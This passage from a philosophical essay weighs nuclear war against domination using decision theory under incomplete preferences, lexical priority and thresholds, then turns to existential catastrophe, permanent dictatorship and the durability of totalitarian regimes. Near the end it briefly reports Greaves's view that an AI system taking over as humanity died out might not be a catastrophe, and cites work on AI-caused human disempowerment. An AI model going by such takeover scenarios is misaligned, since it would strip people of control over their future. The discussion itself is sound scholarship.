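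McMahan's premise 6 conflicts with Kavka's principle less often than the two men's opposite conclusions suggest. If disarmament raises the risk of domination by no more than it lowers the risk of war, the total risk of disaster does not go up, and Kavka's principle gives no reason to prefer deterrence. The two conflict when disarmament raises the risk of domination by more than it lowers the risk of war, but not "significantly" more. Kavka conceded that if war under deterrence were very likely, there would be little hope of avoiding disaster and it would matter more to limit it. McMahan, for his part, conceded that it might be rational to keep the deterrent if disarmament made domination almost certain.

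Adding up the two risks also leads to the same choices as an expected-value calculation in which war and domination are equally bad. Kavka thought war was worse, so his principle leaves out something he believed he knew. He could reply that people who don't know how much worse it would be should concentrate on avoiding both disasters. This is sensible if the two are fairly close in badness, but much less so if one would end the human race and the other would last ten years. Without further limits, the principle would require choosing a 5 per cent chance of extinction over a 6 per cent chance of a brief occupation.

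A principle that never uses the ranking of the two disasters still assumes a rate at which to trade their probabilities, though it might appeal to someone who thinks the disasters are unranked. Such a person has no more reason to exchange one percentage point of one risk for one percentage point of the other than for two or three.

Kavka returned to the subject in 1987 and defended a narrower position. He thought minimum deterrence was far better, on utilitarian grounds, than the superpowers' existing policies, and he compared only minimum deterrence with disarmament. McMahan condemned the existing policy, but his conclusion did not rule out minimum deterrence, so by then both could have been right.

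In *The Ethics of the Bomb*, Sinnott-Armstrong (1990) describes teaching these arguments to students at Dartmouth College. Most of them thought an all-out nuclear war would be worse for most people in the world than Soviet domination. He told them that every principle for choosing under this much uncertainty was controversial. He also suggested that both policies might be somewhat wrong and neither objectively more wrong. This could be true even if the students had ranked the outcomes correctly, because the difficulty may lie in the risks or in the intention to retaliate.

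### Whether war is worse for every value

Consequentialists could answer Grisez without finding a common scale if they could show that nuclear war would be worse than domination for life, liberty and fairness alike. Parts of McMahan's argument come close to showing this, especially his claim that a war would destroy the freedom it was supposed to protect.

Nuclear war and domination are easiest to compare on loss of life. Almost any large nuclear war would kill more people than an occupation like the one Poland lived under. The main exception is domination that itself involves enormous violence, such as the wars Grisez expected the Soviets to fight against China and other rivals.

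It is harder to show that a war would be worse for liberty. Howard's prediction of authoritarian government after a war is plausible, but it leaves open how long such government would last. In the earlier example of a federation of 300 million people, a fifty-year occupation took away 15 billion person-years of self-government. The war took away 4.5 billion, including the years that the 50 million dead would otherwise have lived in freedom. Emergency rule would have to last about 52 years instead of ten for the war to eliminate as much liberty as the occupation.

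Even a war that killed all 300 million people would deprive them of only 12 billion years of self-government, if each had forty years left to live. The occupation's total is higher because it includes people born during the fifty years. If we also count the people whom the war prevents from being born, the war's total is at least 15 billion over the same period, and the loss continues after the occupation would have ended. So whether the deadliest war is worse for liberty depends on whether unborn people count, which McMahan and Narveson disagree about. It is also odd to describe the dead as unfree, because although killing people takes away everything they might have done, nobody dominates them afterwards.

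Kenny gives a different reason for thinking that a nuclear war would defeat its purpose. He argues that a Western country that won a one-sided nuclear war by massacring the enemy's people would have destroyed its own claim to have values worth fighting and dying for, and that its institutions would deserve no more loyalty than those of Hitler's Germany. This may be true, but it is a judgement about what the institutions deserve, and the citizens might still be able to vote, publish and worship as before. Someone who counted only liberty would therefore leave out the terrible crime by which they had kept it.

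Fairness gives the least support to the claim. On Broome's comparative account, a war that killed everybody would be less unfair than a dictatorship that favoured party officials. A war that spared some people would be unfair to its victims, many of whom had no part in the quarrel. Lackey calculated in 1985 that the five countries practising nuclear deterrence had about a third of the world's population. He cites the legal scholar George Fletcher's view that imposing a risk on others is fair only if they can impose a similar risk in return, which countries without nuclear weapons could not do. But this objection applies to the policy of deterrence even if no war ever happens. None of these writers compares the outcomes themselves, which would require weighing the unfairness of who died, and of who got food and medicine afterwards, against decades of unfair treatment under Soviet rule.

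The claim that war is worse in every respect therefore holds for some people but not others. Poles and Russians already lived under Soviet rule, so extending it to the West would take little liberty from them directly, though it might end their hope of outside help. A nuclear war would kill tens of millions of them and probably leave the rest no freer. Much the same is true of people in neutral dictatorships, if the war reached them. Americans and Western Europeans had far more liberty to lose. For them, war is worse for both life and liberty only if it kills nearly everyone and unborn generations are counted, or if it leaves the survivors under authoritarian rule for about as long as Soviet rule would have lasted.

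## Choosing between risks when the outcomes are not fully ranked

Officials who cannot rank war against domination overall still have to choose a defence policy. They can sometimes rank two policies clearly without ranking the disasters.

### Three policies and a range of weights

Suppose a country can keep its nuclear weapons (policy R) or give them up (policy U). In this invented example, R carries a 10 per cent risk of war and a 2 per cent risk of domination, while U carries a 2 per cent risk of war and a 30 per cent risk of domination. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the two disasters never happen together and that peace involves no loss. Domination counts as a loss of 1 and war as a loss of *k*.

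The expected loss is 0.10*k* + 0.02 under R and 0.02*k* + 0.30 under U, so U is better when *k* exceeds 3.5. The threshold is 28 divided by 8 because, compared with R, U adds 28 percentage points to the risk of domination and takes 8 off the risk of war.

If *k* had one correct value, we would only need to know whether it was above 3.5. Suppose instead that no single value is correct, and that every value in a weight range from 0.5 to 20 is reasonable. The disasters are then unranked, because domination is twice as bad as war at the bottom of the range and war is twenty times as bad as domination at the top. R and U are also unranked, because R has the lower expected loss when *k* is 0.5 (0.07, against 0.31 for U) and U has the lower expected loss when *k* is 20 (0.70, against 2.02 for R).

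Now suppose the country could give up its nuclear weapons and join a strong conventional alliance (policy V), which would carry a 2 per cent risk of war and a 5 per cent risk of domination.

| Policy | Risk of war | Risk of domination | Better than R when |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 10% | 2% | – |
| U | 2% | 30% | *k* is above 3.5 |
| V | 2% | 5% | *k* is above 0.375 |

V is better than R at every weight in the range, even though the disasters remain unranked. A minister who thinks domination is twice as bad as war and a colleague who thinks war is twenty times as bad as domination should both choose V, so they don't need to settle their disagreement first.

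As with the earlier ranking of peace, subjugation and war, agreeing that war is worse may not settle the policy. R and U would still be unranked if the range ran from 1.5 to 20. If it ran from 0.5 to 3, the disasters would be unranked but R would be better than U on every weight. (Kavka's principle, which in effect sets *k* at 1, also favours R over U.)

These results depend on the limits of the range. If *k* could be 0.1, the expected loss would be 0.03 under R and 0.052 under V, so R would be better at that weight. If *k* could take any positive value, one policy would rank above another only if it was no worse on either risk and better on at least one. This rule is close to the test that Grisez and his colleagues set for calling an option unqualifiedly better. V would still rank above U, which has the same risk of war and a higher risk of domination, but V and R would be unranked. But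 anyone who accepts limits to the middle band of unranked wars cannot allow *k* to take every positive value.

The limits themselves may be vague. If it is indeterminate whether 0.3 is a reasonable weight, it is also indeterminate whether V beats R.

No one knows the risks precisely either. Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, considers what happens when both the probabilities and the values are imprecise. Under the cautious extension of the rule, which she goes on to criticise, one option ranks above another only if it does better on every combination of a reasonable probability and a reasonable weight. Suppose the risk of war under R might be as low as 4 per cent. V would then take only 2 points off that risk while still adding 3 points to the risk of domination, so it would be better only if *k* was above 1.5. Some reasonable weights are lower than this, so R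 and V would become unranked.

### Expected utility without completeness

The standard argument for calculating expected utility comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in the 1940s that a single scale can represent a person's preferences between gambles if those preferences meet four conditions. Completeness means that, for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that someone who prefers the first of three gambles to the second, and the second to the third, also prefers the first to the third. Independence means that a preference between two gambles stays the same when we mix each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble. Continuity rules out treating any outcome as infinitely worse than another.

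People who do not rank war and domination against each other violate completeness but can still satisfy the other conditions. The mathematician Robert Aumann studied preferences of this kind in 1962. In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of utility scales can represent such preferences. One gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high on every scale in the set.

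Doody (2019), in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, explains how to build such a set. We start with the person's incomplete preferences and consider every coherent way of filling the gaps without changing any preference they already have. Each way gives a complete ordering, to which we can apply the ordinary calculation. The person should prefer one gamble to another if every ordering ranks the first higher. When the only outcomes are peace, domination and war, we can set the utility of peace at 0 and domination at −1, so the orderings differ only in the number they assign to war. The weight range is the set of these numbers, with the minus signs removed.

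Together with Sen's test, this gives the rule that a policy is permissible if no available alternative is better on every weight in the range. R and U are both permissible if they are the only options, but if V is also available, only V is permissible.

The rule can permit too much when there are several options. A third policy, M, might carry a 6 per cent risk of war and a 20 per cent risk of domination. R is better than M only when *k* is below 4.5, and U is better than M only when *k* is above 2.5. Neither is better than M on every weight, so the rule allows a government to choose M. But at least one of them is better than M whatever *k* is, so M is never the best of the three. The American philosopher Isaac Levi defended a stricter rule that would exclude M, because it permits an option only if that option is best on at least one reasonable weighting.

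Levi's rule seems better in this case. A government could toss a coin to choose between R and U, which would give it a 6 per cent risk of war and only a 16 per cent risk of domination. That is better than M under every weighting, so even the more generous rule excludes M once the coin toss is an option.

Averaging the weights does not avoid these complications, because the result can depend on which disaster we choose as the unit. If one adviser thinks *k* is 0.5 and another thinks it is 20, the average is 10.25, which favours U. If we instead count war as a loss of 1 and ask how bad domination is, the same opinions give 2 and 0.05, which average 1.025. The expected loss is then about 0.12 under R and 0.33 under U, so R is better.

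### When one value always comes first

Giving one value absolute priority is the limiting case of these calculations. If life has absolute priority over liberty, *k* is in effect infinite and the policy with the lower risk of war is always better. If liberty has absolute priority, *k* is in effect zero and only the risk of domination matters, unless two policies carry exactly the same risk of it. People who hold either view have complete preferences, but those preferences violate continuity. For example, someone who puts life first would choose certain domination over almost certain peace with a one-in-a-billion chance of war.

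The American journalist Jonathan Schell came close to this view in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). He thought nuclear war might cause human extinction. He considered extinction different in kind from other losses because it would also prevent all future generations from existing and leave nobody for whom anything could be good or bad. He concluded that people had no right to risk it, even if the chance was small, because "a fraction of infinity is still infinity".

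Taken literally, this arithmetic cannot rank R and U, because if a 10 per cent chance of an infinite loss is infinitely bad, so is a 2 per cent chance. Schell himself stressed that humanity cannot unlearn how to make nuclear weapons, so no policy removes the danger entirely. To prefer a safer policy, his readers have to compare the probabilities directly and treat any reduction in the chance of extinction as more important than everything else. His argument also applies only to extinction, so it gives no reason to count a war that kills 50 million people, but leaves the rest of humanity alive, as an infinite loss.

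A more general argument for putting life first is that people have to be alive to be free. Death therefore takes from a person whatever liberty domination would have taken, along with everything else in that person's life. But this does not show that one person's life matters more than the liberty of a million others, who would still be alive to use it. A precondition is also not always more valuable than what it makes possible. Tolstoy needed paper to write his novels, but the paper was not worth more than the novels. If life mattered only because it made liberty possible, there would be little reason to save lives that could never be free, and Jaspers's conclusion would seem more plausible than Schell's.

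In *Basic Rights* (1980), the philosopher Henry Shue argued that people need physical security and enough to live on before they can enjoy any other right. But he made the same argument for some liberties, including political participation, because people without them cannot protect their security against those in power, as a slave state illustrates. Since security and these liberties depend on each other, this argument does not rank either above the other.

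The best-known version of the priority of liberty comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that a just society would not trade basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote, for greater wealth, and could restrict them only for the sake of liberty. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, takes the term "lexical priority" from Rawls, but Rawls's version is much less extreme because he attached conditions to it. He thought it applied only where circumstances allowed people to exercise these liberties effectively, and that a poorer society might limit some of them if necessary to reach that point. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he added that meeting people's basic needs might have to come first. He also doubted that any strict ordering could be correct in general, though he thought one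 might be a good approximation under special conditions.

Rawls was comparing liberty with economic gain, not with millions of deaths. A country devastated by nuclear war would probably not meet his conditions for giving liberty priority, so his theory does not support accepting such a war to avoid a slightly higher risk of domination. He did think a state could conscript people to defend liberty, and so could sometimes put lives at risk for it, but every moderate view allows that too.

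Few people could accept what strict priority implies about risk. Suppose a policy would lower the risk of war from 10 per cent to 9.999 per cent but make domination certain if war did not come. The risk of domination would rise from 2 per cent under R to 90.001 per cent. Someone who puts life first has to prefer this policy to R, though on the earlier calculation it would be better only if *k* was above 88,001. Someone who puts liberty first likewise has to prefer a policy that lowers the risk of domination from 2 per cent to 1.999 per cent but makes war certain if domination does not come.

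### Thresholds of probability

People who want to keep absolute priority may answer that very small probabilities should not count. Huemer considers three forms the priority could take. It might apply to any risk above zero, which leads to the results just described. It might apply only to certainties, but then it would hardly ever apply, since almost nothing is certain. Or it might apply only to risks above some threshold, so that people could trade off smaller risks in the ordinary way.

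Huemer argues that the threshold leads to a paradox, even though it looks like a sensible compromise. Suppose a government puts life first but will accept a risk of war below 1 per cent for the sake of other values. Two small neighbours each ask it to guarantee their protection. Each guarantee would save millions of people from domination and carry an independent 0.8 per cent risk of war. The government may therefore give either guarantee, whether or not it gives the other. But if it gives both, the total risk is about 1.6 per cent, which it must not accept. Huemer thinks this violates the principle that two rights do not make a wrong. If each of two acts is right whether or not a person performs the other, it should be right to perform both.

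Huemer shows why the words "whether or not" are important by imagining a bomb-disposal officer who can make a bomb safe by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but will set it off by cutting both. Her case is not a counterexample to his principle, because cutting the red wire is right only if she does not cut the blue one.

A defender of thresholds might treat the guarantees in the same way, so that giving the first makes it wrong to give the second. The government would then have to add up the risks it takes over time. If it runs a 0.1 per cent risk of war every year, the total passes 1 per cent in the eleventh year, and a policy that was permissible for a decade becomes forbidden although nothing else has changed. If each new government starts again from zero, two successive governments that serve six years each may together run a total risk that would be forbidden to one government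 serving twelve years. If each inherits the risks its predecessors took, a country with a long enough history would be forbidden to run any risk at all. Huemer makes the same objection about juries. A juror who had once helped to convict someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence would need stronger evidence at the next trial than a first-time juror.

Another version limits the risk to each person instead of the total risk. Huemer replies with the example of a soldier in a just war who can end it by shooting the enemy leader's brother or by firing a nuclear missile at a city. The brother has a 10.1 per cent chance of being innocent. A computer would choose the city at random from ten, each with a million innocent inhabitants, so each inhabitant has a 10 per cent chance of living in the chosen city. If nobody may face more than a 10 per cent risk of having their rights violated, the soldier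 must not shoot the brother but may fire the missile, which hardly anyone would accept.

Ignoring small differences in risk, instead of small risks, doesn't help. If raising the risk of war by a thousandth of a percentage point never matters, ten thousand such increases would take a country from no risk to a 10 per cent risk without any of them mattering.

Huemer gives every reason a finite weight and multiplies it by the probability that the reason applies, as the calculations with *k* do. Because *k* can be very large, people can still believe that lives matter far more than liberty. Others think a stricter priority is defensible. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) responds directly to this kind of criticism, arguing that theories with strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* uses a similar structure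 for catastrophic environmental harm. But defenders of any such theory must decide whether a government should accept guaranteed domination to cut the risk of war by a thousandth of a point. If it should not, liberty can outweigh at least some reductions in the risk of war, and the priority of life is not absolute.

### An improvement that nobody can see

Some philosophers reject the rule that one option is better than another if it does better on every weighting, though the rule sounds hard to dispute. They were led to do so by a case that Caspar Hare, a philosopher at MIT, described in *Take the sugar* (2010). Other writers call the problem opaque sweetening, because a person can add a small improvement to an outcome without knowing which outcome it is.

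In a version where the outcomes are war and domination, a government has received an ultimatum and can give one of two replies, both of which lead to disaster. Either hardliners or moderates have just seized power in the rival state, with equal probability, and the reply cannot affect which. The first reply leads to war if one group is in power and to domination if the other is. The second reply swaps these outcomes but adds a small improvement.

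| | Hardliners in power | Moderates in power |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | War | Domination |
| Second reply | Domination, one week shorter | War, with a thousand fewer deaths |

Assume the disasters are unranked and these improvements are too small to rank them. Both replies carry a 50 per cent chance of war and a 50 per cent chance of domination, but the second makes each disaster slightly less bad. The second reply's expected loss is lower on every weight, so the rule requires the government to choose it. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) likewise argues that people should prefer a gamble with the same chances of better outcomes, even when some outcomes are not comparable.

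The opposing argument is that the government knows the second reply cannot turn out better than the first, whoever is in power. If hardliners are in power, the second reply brings a shorter period of domination instead of war. If moderates are in power, it brings a less deadly war instead of domination. In both cases, the two outcomes are unranked. Schoenfield thinks this makes either reply permissible, because in her view expected value matters only as a guide to actual value. In her analogy, a doctor is no longer giving advice about health when recommending spinach over kale to a patient who knows that neither will make them healthier than the other.

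Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, defend a similar principle, on which an act is permissible if its result is no worse than that of any alternative in every possible state of the world. They restrict it to states whose probability does not depend on what the person does. Without that restriction, someone who hears an air-raid siren could reason that they will either die or survive, that a shelter is uncomfortable in both cases, and that they should therefore stay at home. Because defence policies affect the chance of war, we have to apply the principle to states that the policy does not affect, such as who governs the rival state, rather than to "war" and "no war".

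Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue for taking the improvement. They first consider whether we may defer to what we would prefer if we knew everything. Such deference often goes wrong. It would perhaps allow a government not to prefer the second reply now, because a fully informed government would not prefer that reply's result. But suppose one person wins a slightly better prize if a coin lands heads, and another wins it if the coin lands tails. Someone choosing between these positions knows that they would prefer one of them with full information, but they should still be indifferent before the toss.

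They also think that a preference between gambles should reflect the considerations that make the outcomes better or worse. This supports the second reply, which carries the same chances of war and domination as the first but fewer expected deaths and less expected time under occupation. A government that cares about lives and liberty therefore has two reasons to choose it, and ignores both if it considers only whether one outcome is better overall in each possible state of the world.

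Their main argument adds a third outcome that is worse than war or domination in every respect, which could be a war followed by the same period of domination. If a coin toss decided between plain war and this combined disaster, most people would be indifferent about which outcome went with heads. The same would be true of a coin toss between plain domination and the combined disaster. These comparisons should not trouble people who consider war and domination unranked, because the combined disaster is clearly worse than either.

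Suppose a gamble has three equally likely states, one bringing war, one domination and one the combined disaster. If we swap the combined disaster with war, then with domination, then with war again, war and domination trade places and the combined disaster returns to where it started. None of these swaps makes the gamble better or worse. Because the state with the combined disaster is the same at the beginning and the end, Francis and Gustafsson conclude that we can ignore it. That leaves an equal chance of war and domination, and swapping the two should not matter there either. The second reply makes this swap and adds an improvement, so it is better than the first.

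The argument assumes that preferences are transitive and that, when comparing two gambles, people can ignore any state in which both have the same result. Both assumptions are plausible, but Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* shows that plausible assumptions can still have uncomfortable consequences. In a version of Doody's example, the government can choose a plan that is certain to give nine-tenths of the improvement, either saving 900 people in the war or ending the occupation 6.3 days early. Alternatively, it can roll a die. If the die lands on one, the government gives the first reply with no improvement. On any other number, it gives the second reply with the full improvement.

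The certain plan is better whatever weights are used, because rolling the die gives only five-sixths of the improvement on average. Yet in five cases out of six, the die leads to the same disaster as the plan, but with a larger improvement. In the remaining case, it leads to the other disaster, which is not ranked against the first. So rolling the die never turns out worse than the plan and will probably turn out better. Doody thinks it is hard to see how rolling it could be irrational.

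This is the strongest case against deciding by every weight, but the alternative also has a problem. Francis and Gustafsson consider a rule that requires people to prefer an option that is better in some states and worse in none. They describe three gambles, each with equal chances of domination, war and a slightly less deadly war, arranged differently across three states. The first gamble is better than the second in one state and unranked against it in the other two. The second compares the same way with the third, and the third with the first, so the rule would require people to have circular preferences. Doody avoids the circle by claiming only that rolling the die is permissible, not that people must prefer it. But Francis and Gustafsson reply that his reasons for permitting the choice are equally good reasons for preferring it.

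The case for taking the improvement seems stronger, because the improvement does better on both lives and liberty. The ranking of V above R depends less on this dispute. R leads to some disaster 12 per cent of the time and V only 7 per cent, so there must be states in which V brings peace and R does not. Nobody could be certain in advance that V would not turn out better, so Schoenfield's principle does not imply that the government may choose R. But if she is right, agreement on every weight is not enough to establish that the government must choose V.

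### Changing course

A series of permissible choices can also go wrong. Suppose a government starts with R, which carries a 10 per cent risk of war and a 2 per cent risk of domination. It switches to U, which is permissible because the two are unranked. Some years later it wants to rearm, but the best policy then available is Q, with an 11 per cent risk of war and a 3 per cent risk of domination. U is better than Q only if *k* is above 3, so these are unranked too and the government may switch again. Both risks are now higher than they were under R, although each switch was permissible.

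If R becomes available again, the government should be willing to pay something to return to it. It could then repeat the sequence and pay each time. Decision theorists call this a money pump, and many regard it as a sign of irrational preferences. Francis and Gustafsson note, however, that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against circular preferences. The government could avoid the loss by refusing any policy worse than one it had already turned down. Bales and colleagues mention planning and attention to past choices as possible solutions, and Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, argues that people with incomplete preferences can still be rational over a sequence of choices.

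According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome answers that choosing one option over another also decides against inferior versions of the rejected option. A person who chooses law over music has already decided against a less successful musical career. Similarly, a government that chose U over R has already decided against Q and should keep to U. It may change its mind, but only by repudiating its earlier choice. Endorsing both choices at the same time would be puzzling, but Broome does not think people are irrational just because they end up worse off than they could have been.

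Chang's answer is that when two options are on a par, the reasons we already have do not settle the choice, but we can create a new reason for one option by committing to it. Someone who commits to a legal career then has more reason to continue in law than to switch to a slightly worse career in music. A government that committed itself to U would likewise have a reason to reject Q. This account explains why people do not drift from one career to another, but it is less convincing for decisions about other people's lives. It is harder to see how a minister's commitment could give citizens who prefer Q a reason to accept a higher risk of domination.

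Neither answer helps much when different people make the successive choices. Suppose one party always takes *k* to be 10 and its rival always takes it to be 1. The first party wins an election and replaces R with U, which is better if *k* is 10. The second party later wins and replaces U with Q, which is better if *k* is 1. Neither party has changed its mind or broken a commitment, but the country now has a higher risk of both war and domination than under R.

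## Human extinction and permanent dictatorship on one scale

A government that regrets its defence policy can usually change it, even if its options have got worse in the meantime. Nobody could change course after human extinction, and perhaps nobody could under a dictatorship that controlled the whole world. Some philosophers now put these two outcomes in one category, because either would prevent humanity from achieving most of what it still might. If this lost potential is a quantity, it might be the common scale that Grisez said did not exist.

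### Existential catastrophe

According to *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first used the term "existential risk" in 2002 to mean a risk that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe more simply as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This could happen through extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recover, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form "with little or no value".

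Ord also classifies dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them, according to the EA Forum's entry on dystopias. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia. Some people want an enforced dystopia and impose it on everyone else, as the Party does in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In a desired dystopia, most people are content with how they live, although their civilisation has lost nearly everything of value. Permanent dictatorship is normally an enforced dystopia, but a regime that taught its subjects to love it might produce a desired one. To call that outcome a catastrophe, we have to judge that their way of life is worth very little, and they would disagree.

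Two existential catastrophes can differ greatly in value. Suppose a free and flourishing future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and any outcome worth less than 10 counts as an existential catastrophe. A dictatorship worth 8 and one worth −50 would both qualify, though the first would be better than extinction and the second much worse. Ord's definition doesn't specify which dictatorships would leave so little value. He stipulates that an unrecoverable dystopia has little or no value, so a regime under which people still had fairly good lives would not count, however long it lasted.

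### What "potential" measures

Ord deliberately left open how the futures available to humanity determine its potential. His earlier paper with Owen Cotton-Barratt, *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), defines an existential catastrophe more exactly, as an event that causes a large loss in the expected value of the future. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, suggests that the two definitions are equivalent on the best understanding of "potential".

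Calculating an expected value requires assigning a value to each possible future. Huemer, who criticised strict priorities between values, uses the number of lives in an essay on the case for tyranny (Huemer, 2020). He supposes that humanity lasts another million years with a population of 8 billion and an average lifespan of 80 years. That gives 100 trillion future lives, so even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives. He admits that the figures are guesses.

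A world dictatorship that kept the same population for the same million years would also contain 100 trillion lives, so no lives would be lost by a simple count. To compare it with extinction, we need to know how good those lives would be. Let a free life be worth 1 and an average life under the dictatorship be worth *q*. Extinction loses 100 trillion units of value, and the dictatorship loses 100 trillion times (1 − *q*). That is 70 trillion if *q* is 0.3 and 120 trillion if *q* is −0.2. The dictatorship is worse than extinction only if *q* is below zero, meaning that an average life under it is worse than no life at all.

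The size of the future does not affect this ranking, because it multiplies both losses equally. The ranking depends on *q*, and to estimate *q* we have to decide how much of a good life is left without political freedom. If the regime resembled Poland in the 1980s, McMahan would put *q* well above zero. Jaspers, who saw little left of a human life without freedom, might have put it close to zero. So "potential" is a covering consideration in Chang's sense, but people still have to weigh life against liberty to apply it. If every *q* from −0.2 to 0.3 is reasonable, extinction and the dictatorship are unranked, as war and domination were when the range of weights was wide.

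People also disagree about whether the loss of liberty counts in itself. One of Greaves's examples of an existential catastrophe is an oppressive regime that takes permanent control of the world and leaves most future people with very low welfare. She allows that a large enough loss of something other than welfare could count in principle. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define "permanent human disempowerment" as the permanent loss of any meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and of any realistic way to regain it, even if people survive and prosper. They treat extinction, irreversible collapse and disempowerment as overlapping but not equivalent outcomes, and their definitions do not rank them.

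Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as premature human extinction, or worse. This makes some dictatorships as bad as extinction by stipulation, and extinction works as a benchmark only if it would be enormously bad. Greaves assumes this for simplicity but notes that it is controversial. People who agree with Narveson may not count the absence of future generations as a loss. Others give so much priority to preventing suffering that they might welcome extinction as an end to it, and some think humanity does more harm to animals than good to itself. Greaves points out that people with such views may still regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe, and they could easily conclude that it would be worse than extinction.

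The life that matters on this scale need not be human. Greaves thinks it would not necessarily be a catastrophe if another intelligent and sentient species replaced us, or if an AI system without feelings took over and humanity died out, provided the system went on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. The deaths of all 8 billion people now alive would be only 0.008 per cent of Huemer's 100 trillion. Anyone who thinks, as Kant and Grisez did, that no person can replace another will find that this scale leaves out most of what would be wrong with killing everybody.

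*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, raises a related objection to Bostrom's definition. People who commit genocide try to permanently remake the human condition by eliminating some ways of being human, so genocide seems to curtail humanity's potential even though most of humanity survives. Whether the curtailment is "drastic" depends on how much of humanity's value lies in the variety of its peoples, which Bostrom's definition does not specify.

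### Domination can end

We may be able to rank the two outcomes without agreeing on a value for *q*, because people can recover from domination but not from extinction. Russell relied on this difference in his reply to Hook, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, only 33 years after their debate. If people survive and later regain their freedom, even a long period of domination might take away only a small part of the future.

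Suppose life under a world dictatorship is so bad that *q* is −0.5, the regime lasts for part of Huemer's million years, and everyone born afterwards has a life worth 1. The future as a whole is then better than extinction unless the regime lasts for more than two-thirds of it, or about 667,000 years. A thousand-year regime would reduce the value of the future by 0.15 per cent.

This calculation assumes that good lives later can make up for terrible lives earlier. Many people would reject that, because the regime's victims gain nothing from the happiness of their distant descendants. With the population Huemer assumes, 100 billion people would live under a regime that lasted a thousand years. Someone might reasonably think that nothing could compensate for misery on that scale, but they would then no longer be measuring a disaster by the share of the future it destroys.

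If nobody could ever remove the regime, humanity could not recover from it, and the argument from permanence would be much weaker. But a dictatorship that lasts until the end of human history still leaves more value than extinction if *q* is above zero. Permanence makes the dictatorship worse than extinction only if life under it is worse than no life, since no better period would follow to make up for it.

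A regime can also be extremely durable without being permanent. If it had a 1 per cent chance of falling each year, it would last a century on average, and its chance of lasting a thousand years would be about 1 in 23,000. If the yearly chance were 0.01 per cent, the regime would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, but it would last 10,000 years on average, which is only 1 per cent of a million. To destroy most of humanity's potential, a regime would have to reduce its yearly chance of falling almost to zero and keep it there.

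Greaves notes that if an existential catastrophe is defined as an event that actually destroys most of the future's value, people living under a new world dictatorship could never be sure that the takeover was one, since the regime might turn out to be short-lived. A definition based on expected value avoids this problem, because people can judge the takeover by how likely the dictatorship is to last. But that judgment requires predicting politics over an enormous period, for which history offers few precedents.

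### Why totalitarian regimes fell

The economist Bryan Caplan studied twentieth-century totalitarian regimes in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). By the estimates he cites, the Soviet Union killed about 20 million civilians, Nazi Germany 25 million and Maoist China 65 million. All three systems ended or softened before the century was over. Caplan mostly thinks this was luck rather than proof that such systems were bound to fail.

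Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and only military defeat removed him. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Caplan doesn't believe economic failure brought the communist system down, because communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and conditions were much better by the time reform began. He thinks the weak point was succession. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers after Stalin's death, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms ran out of control after he took office in 1985. Caplan argues that the Soviet Union could have avoided collapse if the Politburo had considered only hardliners for the post.

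He also explains that later leaders were less committed because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and party officials had the best view of the outside world. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea has done, but it would then fall behind its neighbours and might eventually be too weak to resist them. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma. Its officials would have no freer country to compare with their own, and it could stagnate for centuries without losing to a rival. Caplan's worry about such a world is that its rulers would have no reason to doubt themselves, whereas Hook had worried that resistance movements would have no outside help.

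New technology might solve the problem of succession in other ways. A ruling party could use brain scans or genetic tests to keep out sceptics, or life-extending medicine could keep a dictator alive indefinitely. Caplan thinks better surveillance of ordinary citizens would matter less. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet Union in fear, and the real threat came from doubters inside the party.

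Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He lowers this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25 per cent if only one country is left. He admits that these figures involve a lot of guesswork. They also include regimes that eventually end, so they are not estimates of permanent dictatorship. A regime that lasted a thousand years would occupy only a thousandth of Huemer's million-year future.

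Caplan argues that totalitarianism could last, but he relies on intuition when he compares it with extinction. He writes that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction" and then quotes Orwell's description of a world of fear, treachery and torment that grows more merciless as it develops. The description is frightening enough to make his judgement plausible, at least for that kind of regime. Yet Caplan also says that drugs or genetic engineering might make people so docile that their rulers would no longer need much violence, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. People in Huxley's world have lost nearly all their liberty but are rarely miserable, so the torments Orwell describes give us no reason to think their extinction would be better.

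### Surveillance to prevent mass destruction

Caplan also worries that people afraid of some other disaster might create a world government and later lose control of it. He concedes that if humanity were doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes what such a situation might be like.

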